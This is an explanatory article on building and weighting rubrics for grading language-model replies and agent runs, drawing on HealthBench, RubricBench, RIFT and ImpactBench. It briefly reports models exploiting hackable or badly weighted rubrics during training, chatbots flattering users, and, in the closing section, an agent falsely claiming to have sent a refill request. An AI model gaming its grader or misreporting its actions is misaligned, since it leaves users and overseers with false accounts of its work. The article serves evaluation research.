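If the strong model meets a criterion 80% of the time and the weak model 30%, the difference is 0.5 and the criterion separates the models well. A criterion that every reply meets scores 0 and doesn't help rank the models. If the difference is below −0.10, the method deletes the criterion on the assumption that it rewards the wrong thing.

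Two further checks reveal gaps in the rubric. In the first, a model writes deliberately bad replies, a reviewer model lists their faults, and any fault the rubric doesn't cover becomes a new criterion. In the second, a model writes a reply meant to meet every criterion, and the reviewer model, which sees only the task and the reply, lists what is still missing. Across four benchmarks, the whole procedure raised the average rank correlation between the rubrics' scores and those of expert rubrics from 0.36 for a first draft to 0.41 after one round and 0.43 after two.

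Choosing criteria by comparing strong and weak models can discard useful ones. Strong models may have faults of their own, such as burying the advice in detail, and a criterion that caught one would get a negative difference and be removed. When the purpose is safety, a criterion such as "tells the user to call an ambulance" is also worth keeping even if all current models meet it.

### Eight ways a rubric can fail

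*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens et al., 2026) gives reviewers a list of faults to look for. Three experts wrote free-form critiques of real rubrics, and GPT-5.2 proposed categories of failure based on those critiques. The experts then revised the categories over four rounds, covering 85 rubrics in all, until they found no new kind of failure. The table gives an example of each failure and the share of rubrics that had it. All the examples except the low-signal one are adapted from the paper.

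| Failure | Example | Human-written | Model-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed", with no definition of either | 53% | 87% |
| Non-atomic | Ten points for a summary that is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging | 26% | 60% |
| Ungrounded | "Totals are correct" for 30 invoices, without the correct totals | 42% | 47% |
| Misaligned or rigid | Points for academic citations in a haiku about winter | 63% | 20% |
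| Missing criteria | The user wants a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and spelling | 47% | 37% |
| Redundant | Separate points for clear writing, clarity of prose and ease of understanding | 26% | 23% |
| Low signal | "The reply is in English and on topic" | 21% | 40% |
| Hackable | Points for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not | 0% | 13% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics, so small differences mean little. The larger differences were that models tended to write vague criteria and bundle several requirements into one, while experts were more precise but often too strict. Experts also left out at least one requirement in nearly half their rubrics.

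Fixing one fault in a criterion can introduce another. Replacing "sufficiently detailed" with "at least 300 words under five headings" removes the subjectivity but makes the criterion rigid and easy to game. Summary statistics can also hide a fault. In a later version of RIFT, researchers deliberately merged criteria, and the average relevance to the task went up because a combined criterion touches on more of the task. A team that tried to maximize average relevance would therefore end up with a less atomic rubric.

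Automatic checks catch only some of these failures. When GPT-5.2 was given the list and asked to find each failure in 50 rubrics, it detected subjective wording well, with an F1 of 0.86, but correctly identified no hackable rubrics.

### Expert criteria against generated ones

If models could write criteria as well as experts, most of these steps would be unnecessary. RubricBench tests most directly whether they can. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers, with the better one in each pair labeled by humans. Zhang and colleagues favored pairs that are easy to misjudge, such as those where the worse answer is better formatted, more confident or at least one and a half times as long as the better one. A judge model picks the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it has written itself, or with the human annotators' rubric.

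| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Judges scored an average of 26 percentage points higher with human-written rubrics than with their own. Using their own rubrics raised scores by about 6 points over using no rubric, and DeepSeek accounts for nearly half of that gain. Guessing would score 50%.

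Extra computation did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% no matter how many rubrics it generated for each pair, but reached 75% with two of the human criteria. The difference was greatest on safety questions, where judges were right 25% to 39% of the time with generated rubrics and 89% to 95% of the time with human ones.

In one of the simplest cases, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human-written criteria reward an answer that asks for the rate. The model-generated criteria omit this and check the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that made up a rate of 3%.

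The 26-point advantage of human rubrics would probably be smaller on ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues picked pairs on which judges need help. They also found that 54% to 76% of generated criteria, depending on the method, matched no human criterion. They call these hallucinations, which seems too harsh, because the human rubrics deliberately contain only essentials and an unmatched criterion may be sensible but minor. The generated rubrics' more serious problem is that they recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria.

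Human-written rubrics aren't always good. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares three sets of rubrics for the same questions in head-to-head matches. The paper's own automatically generated rubrics won 70% of their matches, rubrics from a simpler automated method won 40%, and human-written ones won 28%. Tkachenko and colleagues left the chemistry questions out of one professional benchmark because the experts' criteria were vague, hedged or inconsistent about numerical precision. But they cite evidence that carelessly generated rubrics can make a judge less accurate.

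### What newer models' rubrics are good for

The RubricBench judges are no longer the strongest models. In October 2026, Skalnes and colleagues tested rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 and two open-weight models on 105 HealthBench conversations. They examined how the criteria changed replies instead of comparing the criteria's wording. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote a reply to each conversation, then edited it as little as possible to meet every generated criterion. The researchers then counted how many of the physicians' criteria the edited reply met that the original had not.

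With Opus 5's rubrics, the edited replies gained a net 11% of the criteria they had missed. With the other two models' rubrics, the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the opposite experiment, Terra edited its replies to fail every generated criterion, and they lost 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met. Generated rubrics are therefore fairly good for detecting that a model has got worse, but of little use for working out how a strong model should improve. All three generators had middling results on the usual measures, such as correlation between scores, which did not reveal this difference.

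The physicians' rubrics may be part of the problem. A strong model already meets the obvious criteria, so many of the unmet ones are probably very specific or disputable. Some may reflect one physician's personal preference, which no generator can predict. OpenAI gives a similar reason for thinking HealthBench is near its noise ceiling.

Some faults in generated rubrics are much more basic. For the woman in labor, the small open-weight model Qwen3-14B wrote ten criteria without being given any examples. Five of them deduct points for good behavior, such as not downplaying the urgency. A grader who applied the rubric literally would award a perfect reply 17 points and deduct 17. Across 300 conversations, Dhole found that rubrics generated without examples gave physicians' replies an average score of −0.04, compared with 0.37 under the physicians' own rubrics. Sign errors probably explain part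 of the gap, and a human editor could correct them quickly.

### A model's draft, revised by experts

In *Xpertbench*, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts a rubric from the task and the expert's reference answer. The task's author or another expert then turns the draft into detailed true-or-false checkpoints, averaging 17 per task. The model doesn't have to work out alone what a good answer contains, because the expert has already written one.

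The RIFT results support having a model draft the rubric and an expert edit it. Models tend to write criteria that are vague or that combine several requirements, and an editor can fix these faults as soon as they see them. A broad draft may also remind the expert of a requirement they would have left out. Qi and colleagues recommend the combination for these reasons, and Tkachenko and colleagues advise always having experts review and improve the rubrics their method produces.

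The main danger is that the expert edits the criteria already in the draft and overlooks missing ones, as Aich and colleagues' simulated experts did. An easy safeguard is to have the expert list the essential requirements before opening the draft.

### Making expert criteria go further

The main argument for automation is cost. Physicians' case-specific criteria are expensive to write and of little direct use for a new conversation, so several groups have tried to reuse the physicians' work instead of replacing it.

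Dhole's method, RubricRAG, searches HealthBench for the 20 conversations most similar to the new one and shows their physician-written rubrics to the model as examples. The rank correlation between scores from the generated rubrics and scores from the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 with no examples to 0.55. With random examples it was 0.47, so the similarity of the examples seems to matter. A model fine-tuned on physicians' rubrics reached 0.46. With retrieved examples, the share of physicians' criteria missing from the generated rubrics fell from 56% to 41%, but the rubrics became more repetitive. For example, they tended to both reward advice to transfer the patient and penalize its absence, as the physicians' own rubrics also tend to do.

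Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, condense the physicians' criteria into a shared rubric. They took the criteria for HealthBench's health data tasks, where leading models did worst, and grouped similar ones using a language model's numerical representations of their meaning. Experts then adjusted the groups, removed outliers and settled on 29 general criteria. For example, a criterion about preserving a patient's details and one about not inventing lab results both became part of a rule against unsupported claims. Two experts checked 500 assignments of criteria to groups, about a tenth of the total, with 95% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.9.

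The researchers used the 29 criteria to train two small models, and scored the results with physicians' case-specific criteria to avoid circularity. These models outperformed models trained on generated rubrics and were competitive with models trained on the physicians' own criteria.

That is impressive for so short a list, but the 29 criteria cannot include the facts of each case. A grader can use them to check whether a reply is consistent with the record, but must rely on its own knowledge to judge whether the recommended dose is right. Dhole found that several judge models distinguished good replies from bad ones better with case-specific criteria than with 37 shared ones, partly because good and bad replies often both met the more general criteria. Shared criteria still worked better than no rubric.

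*Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches trusted medical sources for the missing facts. One model agent splits the retrieved text into single facts, including contraindications and warning signs. Another identifies what the user wants and which details are missing. A third drafts the rubric, and a fourth compares it with the list of facts to fill gaps and remove unsupported criteria. The process takes about six model calls and 43 seconds per case.

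On 254 HealthBench conversations, the resulting rubrics covered 50% of the physicians' requirements. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without a search covered 41%, and a generic rubric covered 4%. When two replies differed in one critical fact, a judge preferred the correct one in 38% of pairs with the new rubrics, 30% with GPT-4o's rubrics and 19% with no rubric. With the new rubrics, the judge rated the other 62% of pairs as ties, so it still missed most of the errors.

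Generated criteria appear to be most useful for training weaker models. When Tkachenko and colleagues used their generated criteria to train Qwen3.5-9B, the model's score on physicians' criteria rose by about a fifth. In a test by Skalnes and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra gained little or nothing from generated criteria. The two studies used different methods, but a likely explanation for the different results is that a small model still has obvious things to learn.

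### Should guidelines overrule experts?

Expert review cannot remove a bias that all the experts share. A physician's criteria reflect the drugs, tests and hospitals the physician is used to, which vary from country to country. About 61% of Xpertbench's contributors are affiliated with leading Chinese institutions. HealthBench's physicians are a more international group, but no single rubric reflects all of their experience. One objection to expert-written rubrics is therefore that medical criteria should rest on published clinical guidelines, which require a review of the evidence, rather than on the rubric writer's opinion.

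This is a good argument when the criterion is about a fact, such as a dose, a treatment threshold or a contraindication. A guideline gives the grader a definite standard to check against, and two physicians who disagree can look it up. It also gives rubric writers a reason to revise a criterion when the evidence changes.

Guidelines are less helpful in deciding what to tell a particular person. The rubrics of Chen, Maiga and colleagues draw on authoritative medical sources but cover only half of what the physicians asked for, though this is a rough test. Better searches would surely raise that figure, and some of the missing criteria may be the local habits that critics object to, but others are clearly worth having. For the woman at the rural health post, a guideline can list which complications need surgery. The physicians added that she should work with the staff to find an ambulance,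 local help or a private vehicle, because the staff could stabilize her while she waited.

Guidelines also differ between countries and often assume equipment that a rural post does not have, so someone still has to decide which guideline applies to the user. A sensible rule is to take the medical facts from the guideline and have the expert choose which ones matter in the case. If the rubric writers record the guideline and its date next to each criterion, a later reviewer can see which criteria need to change.

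## How should criteria be grouped and weighted?

After experts agree on a list of criteria, they sort the criteria into domains and decide how many points each one is worth. Developers use the domains to see what kinds of mistakes an agent makes, and the points determine how much each mistake lowers the agent's score. These decisions affect each other, because a mistake that counts against two domains lowers the score more than the experts intended.

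To prevent this, rubric writers often try to make their domains orthogonal, which can mean two things. One is that the domains are separate by definition, so each fault belongs to only one of them. A wrong dose, for example, counts only against accuracy. The other is that the domains are uncorrelated in the data, so a reply's score in one doesn't help predict its score in another. Good definitions can keep domains separate, but they can't make the scores uncorrelated. A more capable model tends to know more medicine, write more clearly and follow instructions better, so its scores rise in all three domains even if no fault counts twice.

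Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, report a clear example. ImpactBench tests how chatbots treat the people who use them. It has 809 yes-or-no criteria drawn from 26 benchmarks. Of these, 460 describe helpful behavior, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe harmful behavior, such as flattering them excessively. One language model plays a teenager or an adult in a conversation of up to six turns, and another judges whether the behavior occurred. No criterion is in both groups, so helping and avoiding harm are separate by definition. Yet the ten models ranked almost the same on both. The Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, was 0.94:

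$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Grok 4.6 ranked fifth on helping and third on avoiding harm. The two ranks differed by one place for six other models and were the same for the remaining three. The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ is 1 − 60/990, or 0.94.

Across ImpactBench's 14 subject areas, the same correlation was only 0.39. In physical health, for instance, models showed the helpful behavior in 73% of conversations but avoided the harmful behavior in only 35%, often because they offered a diagnosis or recommended medication without a clinician's oversight. A developer can therefore use a model's helpfulness to guess how it ranks on avoiding harm, but not which subjects it will do harm in. A correlation between two domains is hard to interpret without knowing whether it was measured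 across models, subjects or individual replies.

High correlation between two domains' scores isn't a good reason to merge them, because wrong doses and unclear writing, for example, need different fixes. Two domains' definitions can also overlap even when their scores are weakly correlated, because a fault that counts under both hardly affects the correlation if it is rare.

### Testing whether domains overlap

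The rubric's authors can test their domain definitions by having several independent experts sort the criteria. Each expert receives the definitions and the criteria in random order, without the authors' labels, and puts every criterion into one domain. Fleiss' kappa then measures their agreement, correcting for chance as Cohen's kappa does but allowing more than two raters. If half of the experts put "Tells the patient to seek urgent care if she faints" under safety and the other half under completeness, the definitions need a rule for such cases. The experts who checked Health-SCORE's groups had an easier task, because they reviewed existing assignments.

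Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, ran a similar blind test on whole trajectories. Their benchmark measures which of two conflicting values, such as loyalty and fairness, an agent favors during a task. Each task has two reference trajectories, one for each value. Six psychologists read 240 of these without labels and identified the intended value 93.8% of the time. They also rated how well each trajectory represented both values, counting 4 or more as high. The average was 4.61 for the intended value and 1.74 for the opposing one. The low score matters as much as the high one because a trajectory that strongly expressed both values would not help distinguish them.

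Correlations between domain scores can help show whether the domains measure different things. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the standard from psychological testing, which requires convergent evidence (a measure correlates with related measures) and discriminant evidence (it does not correlate with unrelated ones). For a medical rubric, the accuracy score should correlate more strongly with a pharmacist's count of factual errors than with the communication score. If it doesn't, the two domains may share criteria, or the grader may be letting one impression affect both scores.

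Removing one domain at a time shows how much the overall result depends on each. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did this with their 26 source benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra led GPT-5.6 Luna by 0.2 points on helpful behavior, but removing either of two benchmarks put Luna ahead. On avoiding harm, Terra led by 2.1 points and stayed ahead whichever benchmark was removed. The test doesn't measure overlap, because a domain whose removal changes nothing may duplicate the others or may have too few points to matter.

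Aich and colleagues describe a version for single criteria that does detect overlap. The reviewer imagines removing a criterion from the rubric. If the rubric would still evaluate the same things and only the points would be distributed differently, the criterion is redundant. They make an exception for prerequisites. "The file is valid JSON" (a common data format) and "The file has the required fields" will often fail together, but both should stay because they check different things.

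### One fault, several deductions

A rubric for a patient with heart symptoms might have twelve equally weighted criteria, including "Refers the patient to a cardiologist," "Arranges specialist follow-up" and "Does not leave the patient to manage the symptoms alone." A reply that omits the referral fails all three and loses 3/12 of the score, or 25%. Merging the three into one leaves ten criteria, and the same reply loses 10%. In general, a fault that appears in $k$ of $n$ equally weighted criteria lowers the score by $k/n$, or by $1/(n-k+1)$ after those $k$ criteria are merged.

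Overlapping criteria can inflate a score as well as lower it. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), one answer explains both the benefits and drawbacks of longer hours, while a less informative answer makes a recommendation. The less informative answer wins because three overlapping criteria all reward the recommendation.

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) barred its expert rubric writers from penalizing the same error in two criteria. Software can help enforce such a rule. Dhole calculates the share of criterion pairs in a rubric that are too similar to each other. That catches repeated wording, but it could easily miss the third referral criterion, which never mentions a specialist. Checking which criteria fail together across many replies would catch it, but would also flag criteria that are legitimate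 prerequisites for others.

*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a system that deliberately keeps overlapping criteria. A language model writes criteria from the viewpoints of several roles, and the system deletes only exact duplicates. Its designers argue that asking a model to merge similar criteria would add another fallible judgment, and that when several roles independently raise the same point, it is probably important.

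It is reasonable to treat a criterion as more important when several experts independently ask for it, but a higher weight records this more clearly than repeating the criterion. If three experts ask for a referral, the rubric can include one referral criterion worth three points and nine other criteria worth one point each. A response that misses the referral still loses 3 of the 12 points, and readers can see that the extra weight is deliberate.

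Agent-ValueBench provides some evidence of how well careful rubric writing avoids redundancy. A language model wrote the rubrics and was told to use one item for each behavior unless a single item could not score it cleanly. Psychologists then proofread all 4,335 rubrics and changed about 9% of them. In an audit, psychologists rated 60 finished rubrics on five qualities, each from 1 to 4.

| Quality | Mean rating | Share of ratings at 4 |
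|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 3.92 | 92% |
| Relevance | 3.90 | 90% |
| Grounding in observable evidence | 3.86 | 88% |
| Clarity | 3.78 | 83% |
| Non-redundancy | 3.76 | 82% |

Non-redundancy ranked last by a small margin. A separate check found 97.3% of items non-redundant. With about 11 items per rubric, roughly a quarter of the rubrics could contain a redundant item if such items are spread at random. These ratings also come from people reading the rubrics, who may not notice that two differently worded items always fail together.

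### When the grader blurs the criteria

Even criteria that don't overlap can produce correlated scores if the grader doesn't judge each one separately. Psychologists have known since the early twentieth century that people who form a good overall impression tend to give high marks on every scale. They call this the halo effect.

Marks can be highly correlated without a halo, since students who organize an essay well often have good grammar too. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) separates the two explanations with a statistical model that predicts each mark from the quality of the essay, the strictness of the judge and the difficulty of the scale. Sunkavalli then correlates the differences between the actual and predicted marks. There is a halo if a judge who is more generous about grammar than the model predicts is also more generous about argument.

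Twelve language models marked 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies. Their raw marks correlated at between 0.48 and 0.79. After accounting for differences between the essays, the residuals correlated at only 0.26 on average, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49, so most of the raw correlation reflected those differences.

It is unclear whether models show more halo than people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they might, but it compared models marking Portuguese essays with people marking English ones. When models and trained people marked the same English essays on the same scales, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. The estimates also depend heavily on the method. Halo estimates for the same human raters were between 0 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analyzed them alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when the analysis included the models.

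When Sunkavalli asked six inexpensive models to mark each competency in a separate call, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. The test was exploratory, but it supports HealthBench's practice of grading each criterion separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses one call per criterion in its main runs, citing the research on halo in human raters.

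Yes-or-no verdicts can also change when a model grades criteria together. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares grading each criterion separately with grading the whole list at once. On HealthBench conversations, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B gave the same set of verdicts both ways for only 36% of replies. Random variation does not explain this, because repeated runs of the same model agreed at least 98% of the time. Reordering the list alone sometimes changed a verdict.

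The 36% figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is. The model gave the same verdict in both modes on 88.7% of individual criteria, and with ten criteria per reply, independent disagreements at that rate would leave only 30% of replies with no changed verdicts. Still, about one verdict in nine depended on which other criteria were on the list. The researchers trained models to give the same verdicts in both modes, which raised the share of identical replies from 22% to 34% for a smaller Qwen model but did not raise it for the 32B version on HealthBench.

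Grading each criterion in a separate call costs more, but it makes the correlation test easier to interpret. If two domains correlate strongly when the grader scores all the criteria in one call but much less when it scores them separately, the domain definitions are probably fine.

### Labeling quality and situation separately

In a crossed design, every criterion has two labels, one for the quality it measures, such as accuracy or communication, and one for the situation in which it arises, such as an emergency. HealthBench's axes and themes work this way. A wrong dose given in an emergency is labeled under both accuracy and emergencies but counts only once in the total, and a developer can add up the scores by either label. If "emergencies" were instead a domain beside accuracy and communication, the wrong dose would belong to two domains.

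ImpactBench divides behavior into helpful and harmful in each of three areas of life. The table lists how often the ten models showed helpful behavior and avoided harmful behavior.

| Area | Helpful behavior shown | Harmful behavior avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 68.8% | 44.6% |
| Physical | 74.3% | 61.4% |
| Social | 68.4% | 55.7% |

Models do equally well on helpful behavior in the psychological and social areas, but the crossed table shows that they are much worse at avoiding psychological harm than social harm. For example, a model may make a decision for a user who asked only for help thinking it through.

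ImpactBench's three areas overlap on purpose, because its designers did not think a single correct classification of human wellbeing was possible. The areas contain 894 entries for 809 criteria. The overlap does not distort the overall scores, which count each conversation once. But averaging the three area scores to get a total would give extra weight to criteria that appear in more than one area.

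Combining axes with themes also divides the data into small groups. HealthBench has five axes and seven themes, which makes 35 combinations, so a single rubric leaves most of them empty. Across the full dataset, even the smallest combination should have about 140 criteria if they are spread evenly, which is enough for a rough score. A team with 50 tasks should probably report scores by axis and by theme separately.

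### Who should set the weights?

Equal weights are the simplest choice, but they make a topic's weight depend on how many criteria cover it. Splitting "Names heavy bleeding and stalled labor as warning signs" into two atomic criteria makes each one easier to grade, but it also doubles the points for naming those signs. One solution is to fix each domain's share of the points first. If safety has 40% of the points, splitting a safety criterion only changes how that 40% is divided.

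When experts assign points to criteria, as in HealthBench, someone who knows the case can weight calling an ambulance more heavily than a friendly tone. However, experts use the scale differently. One physician may give 10 points freely while another reserves them for emergencies. Dividing by the points available corrects for how generous each physician is overall, but not for how widely each one spreads the points.

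The intended meaning of the weights also matters. The model that wrote Agent-ValueBench's rubrics had to choose weights from 1 to 5 based on how observable a behavior was, how well it distinguished the two values and how serious its consequences were. A behavior that is easy to see can therefore outweigh a more serious one that is hard to see. That may be sensible for identifying an agent's values, but it would be a bad rule for a medical rubric.

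A third option is to ask people which answer they prefer in each of many pairs, then find the weights that most often give the preferred answer the higher score. This suits a shared rubric, whose criteria recur in many pairs. A criterion in a task-specific rubric appears in only one task, so there is rarely enough data to estimate its weight.

Yang, Pan and colleagues get around this problem by asking a language model which criteria matter more, and they use human preferences to test the resulting weights. Their method compares the criteria two at a time:

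1. The model sees the user's request and two criteria, and says which is more important or that neither is. It answers twice, with the criteria in opposite orders.
2. If both answers favor the same criterion, the method records that this criterion is α times as important as the other, where α is a fixed number above 1. Otherwise it records a ratio of 1.
3. The ratios form a square table, $A$. The method looks for weights $w$ whose ratios match the table as closely as possible, and takes them from the table's principal eigenvector, the solution of $Aw = \lambda_{\max} w$ with the largest $\lambda$.
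4. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, for instance by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, the model sees its earlier answers and compares all the pairs again.

One of the paper's examples shows the effect of this weighting. The question asks for the capital of France. One answer correctly says Paris, and another is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. Suppose the rubric has one criterion for each of these three features. With equal weights, the wrong answer wins by 2/3 to 1/3. If the model rates correctness above the other two criteria and rates those two equally, the weights are in the ratio α : 1 : 1. At α = 2 the answers tie, and at α = 3 the correct one wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

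With ten minor criteria instead of two, however, the wrong answer would win again at α = 3, by 10/13 to 3/13. The method also does little to prevent double counting. When two criteria overlap, the model can rate them equally important, and both then keep their full weight.

The table shows how often each weighting method picked the answer that matched the preference label. All methods used the same criteria and verdicts.

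| Weighting | RubricBench | ResearchQA | JudgeBench | Precise-IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 77.1% | 58.3% | 76.2% | 72.0% |
| Model assigns numbers directly | 77.8% | 58.9% | 77.0% | 72.3% |
| Less weight for correlated criteria | 78.0% | 61.0% | 77.2% | 74.4% |
| Pairwise importance | 79.5% | 61.2% | 78.3% | 76.2% |

Pairwise importance did best on all four benchmarks and on two others, but the gains over equal weights were only 1 to 4 percentage points. The researchers also chose α and the threshold for contradictions separately for each benchmark, which may slightly inflate the gains. By comparison, in tests by Zhang and colleagues on RubricBench, replacing a judge's own criteria with human ones raised accuracy by 26 points. A team with limited expert time should therefore spend most of it on the content of the criteria.

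Small differences in weighting can matter more in training, where a model has thousands of chances to exploit a badly weighted rubric. Yang, Pan and colleagues used rubric scores as rewards to train a small Qwen model. Its length-adjusted win rate on a general chat benchmark rose from 16.7% to 19.1% with equal weights and to 23.5% with pairwise importance weights.

The researchers warn that a language model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in medical rubrics, and suggest that experts supply the comparisons. A physician could probably answer "Which of these two matters more here?" more consistently than "How many points out of 10?" But a rubric with 12 criteria has 66 pairs, so physicians would have to limit themselves to the pairs that are in doubt.

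### Penalties, partial credit and gates

Because all these weights are added together, a reply can make up for a serious failure with enough minor successes. Penalties reduce this problem but don't remove it. A reply that loses 8 points for inventing a fact can recover them by meeting two 4-point criteria about background information.

Partial credit addresses a different weakness, the coarseness of yes-or-no verdicts. Agent-ValueBench scores each item 0, 1 or 2 and describes the behavior that earns each score. The result is the weighted points earned divided by the maximum:

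$$A = R \times \frac{\sum_j w_j \, y_j}{2 \sum_j w_j}$$

Here $y_j$ is the score for item $j$, $w_j$ is its weight and $R$ is the top of the reporting scale. An agent that fully meets an item of weight 5 and partly meets one of weight 3 earns 13 of 16 possible points.

Partial credit adds a boundary that the grader can get wrong. Dong and colleagues compared the model grader with psychologists on 1,080 items and found that they agreed exactly on 91.8%. In the most common disagreement, the psychologists gave 1 and the model gave 2. Agents that leave work half finished would gain most from this leniency. Two yes-or-no criteria, such as "States a dose" and "The dose is within the safe range," can record the same distinction without asking the grader to decide what counts as partial.

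Some failures are too serious for either approach. A gate makes a few criteria critical and caps the score at a fixed value, $c$, if the reply fails any of them:

$$s_{\text{gated}} = \begin{cases} \min(s, c) & \text{if any critical criterion fails} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the patient who is dizzy on her new blood pressure tablet also writes that she has fainted twice and has chest pain. Reply A is thorough but treats the message as routine. Reply B is short and tells her to get emergency care.

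| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to get emergency care now (critical) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Identifies the new tablet as a possible cause | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Asks what other medicines she takes | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Explains how to stand up safely | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Explains how to record her blood pressure | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Additive score | 40 | 30/40 = 0.75 | 23/40 = 0.58 |
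| Score with a cap of 0.40 | | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Adding up the points puts Reply A well ahead. The gate reverses the order, and few clinicians would disagree with the result. A 10-point penalty for failing to mention emergency care would also reverse the order in this example, by lowering Reply A to 0.50. But the effect of a penalty shrinks as the rubric gets longer, while the cap stays at 0.40.

The height of the cap matters too. If Reply B had only said, in plain language, to get emergency care, it would have scored 15/40, or 0.38, and Reply A would have stayed ahead at 0.40. Only a cap of zero, or a separate report of how often each model fails a critical criterion, reliably prevents this.

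A gate also makes the whole score depend on a single verdict, so the grader's errors on that criterion affect the score much more. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a model judge accepted 10.4% of the elements missing from answers but rejected only 0.1% of those present. A gate that relies on such a judge passes too many replies. Conversely, a strict grader that wrongly fails each of five critical criteria 5% of the time will cap the scores of about 23% of good replies.

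Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the same judge's 85 mistakes, so an average error rate is a poor guide to a judge's accuracy on any one criterion. Before making a criterion critical, a team should compare the judge's grades with experts' grades on that criterion alone, and include enough replies that really fail it.

### How much do weights change a ranking?

ImpactBench shows how changing only the weights affects a ranking. Its main scores give every conversation equal weight, so benchmarks with many criteria dominate. Two benchmarks supply 183 of the 349 criteria about harmful behavior. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also calculated the scores with equal weight for each benchmark. The table gives the top five models on avoiding harm, with their ranks in brackets.

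| Model | Conversations weighted equally | Benchmarks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1) | 63.3% (1) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2) | 58.5% (4) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3) | 58.6% (3) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4) | 59.3% (2) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% (5) | 55.9% (5) |

Under the new weights, Luna falls from second to fourth, but less than a point separates those places. First and fifth place don't change, so the weights mainly affect models whose scores were already close.

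Weighting each benchmark equally is not obviously fairer. Two benchmarks have only one criterion each about harmful behavior, which ImpactBench tests in six conversations per model. With equal weights, those six conversations count as much as the 654 from the largest benchmark, so chance affects the result much more.

A domain's influence on a ranking also depends on how much the models differ in it. ImpactBench's models range from 59.2% to 75.1% on helpful behavior, a spread of 15.9 points, and from 29.8% to 68.4% on avoiding harm, a spread of 38.6. Terra scores highest in both domains and DeepSeek V4 Flash scores lowest. If the two domains were weighted equally, Terra's average would be about 27 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Flash's, and 71% of that gap would come from avoiding harm. A domain in which every model scores 95% has no effect on the ranking, however many points the experts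 give it.

The two sets of criteria test different behaviors and may not be equally difficult, so the larger spread doesn't prove that models in general differ more in avoiding harm than in helping. The simulated users also press the model to fail, so the scores don't measure how often these failures happen in ordinary conversations. But the pattern held in all 14 subject areas, so it's unlikely to come from a few odd criteria.

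## What changes when the rubric grades an agent's whole run?

HealthBench's grader judges one written reply, but an agent also changes things outside the conversation. Suppose the patient on the new blood pressure tablet writes a month later to ask for a refill. The agent needs to look up her medicines and send a request to a pharmacy. It tells her the tablets will be ready tomorrow. That message can be clear, kind and medically sound even if the agent ordered the wrong strength or never sent the request.

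The facts can also change while the agent works. The patient may mention halfway through that she has moved, so the pharmacy on file is now wrong. The agent can also usually proceed in more than one acceptable way. If she has no refills left, it can request a new prescription or message her doctor. If she says she has been fainting, it should address that before dealing with the tablets. Some criteria therefore apply only once such a fact comes up during the run.

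### Outcome, process and report

Rubric writers can handle this by separating what the agent achieved, how it went about the task and what it told the user. The table separates these for the refill.

| Part | Criterion | Evidence | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Her record has one new refill, for the right drug and strength | Medication record after the run | Code |
| Outcome | The request went to the pharmacy she uses now | Pharmacy's log and her messages | Code, once a person or model has identified the pharmacy |
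| Outcome | Nothing else in her record changed | Record before and after | Code |
| Process | Looked up her allergies and other medicines before sending the request | Order of the tool calls | Code |
| Process | Asked about new symptoms before sending the request | Messages and tool calls | Model |
| Report | Claims to have sent the request only if it did | Final message and pharmacy's log | Model, with the log in front of it |
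| Report | Tells her where and when to collect the tablets | Final message | Model |

If the pharmacy's system is down, a careful agent that tells the patient about the problem fails on the outcome but passes on process and report. An agent that falsely says it requested the refill also fails on the outcome, and the patient may run out of tablets because she believes it. Grading only the outcome as pass or fail would give both runs the same mark.

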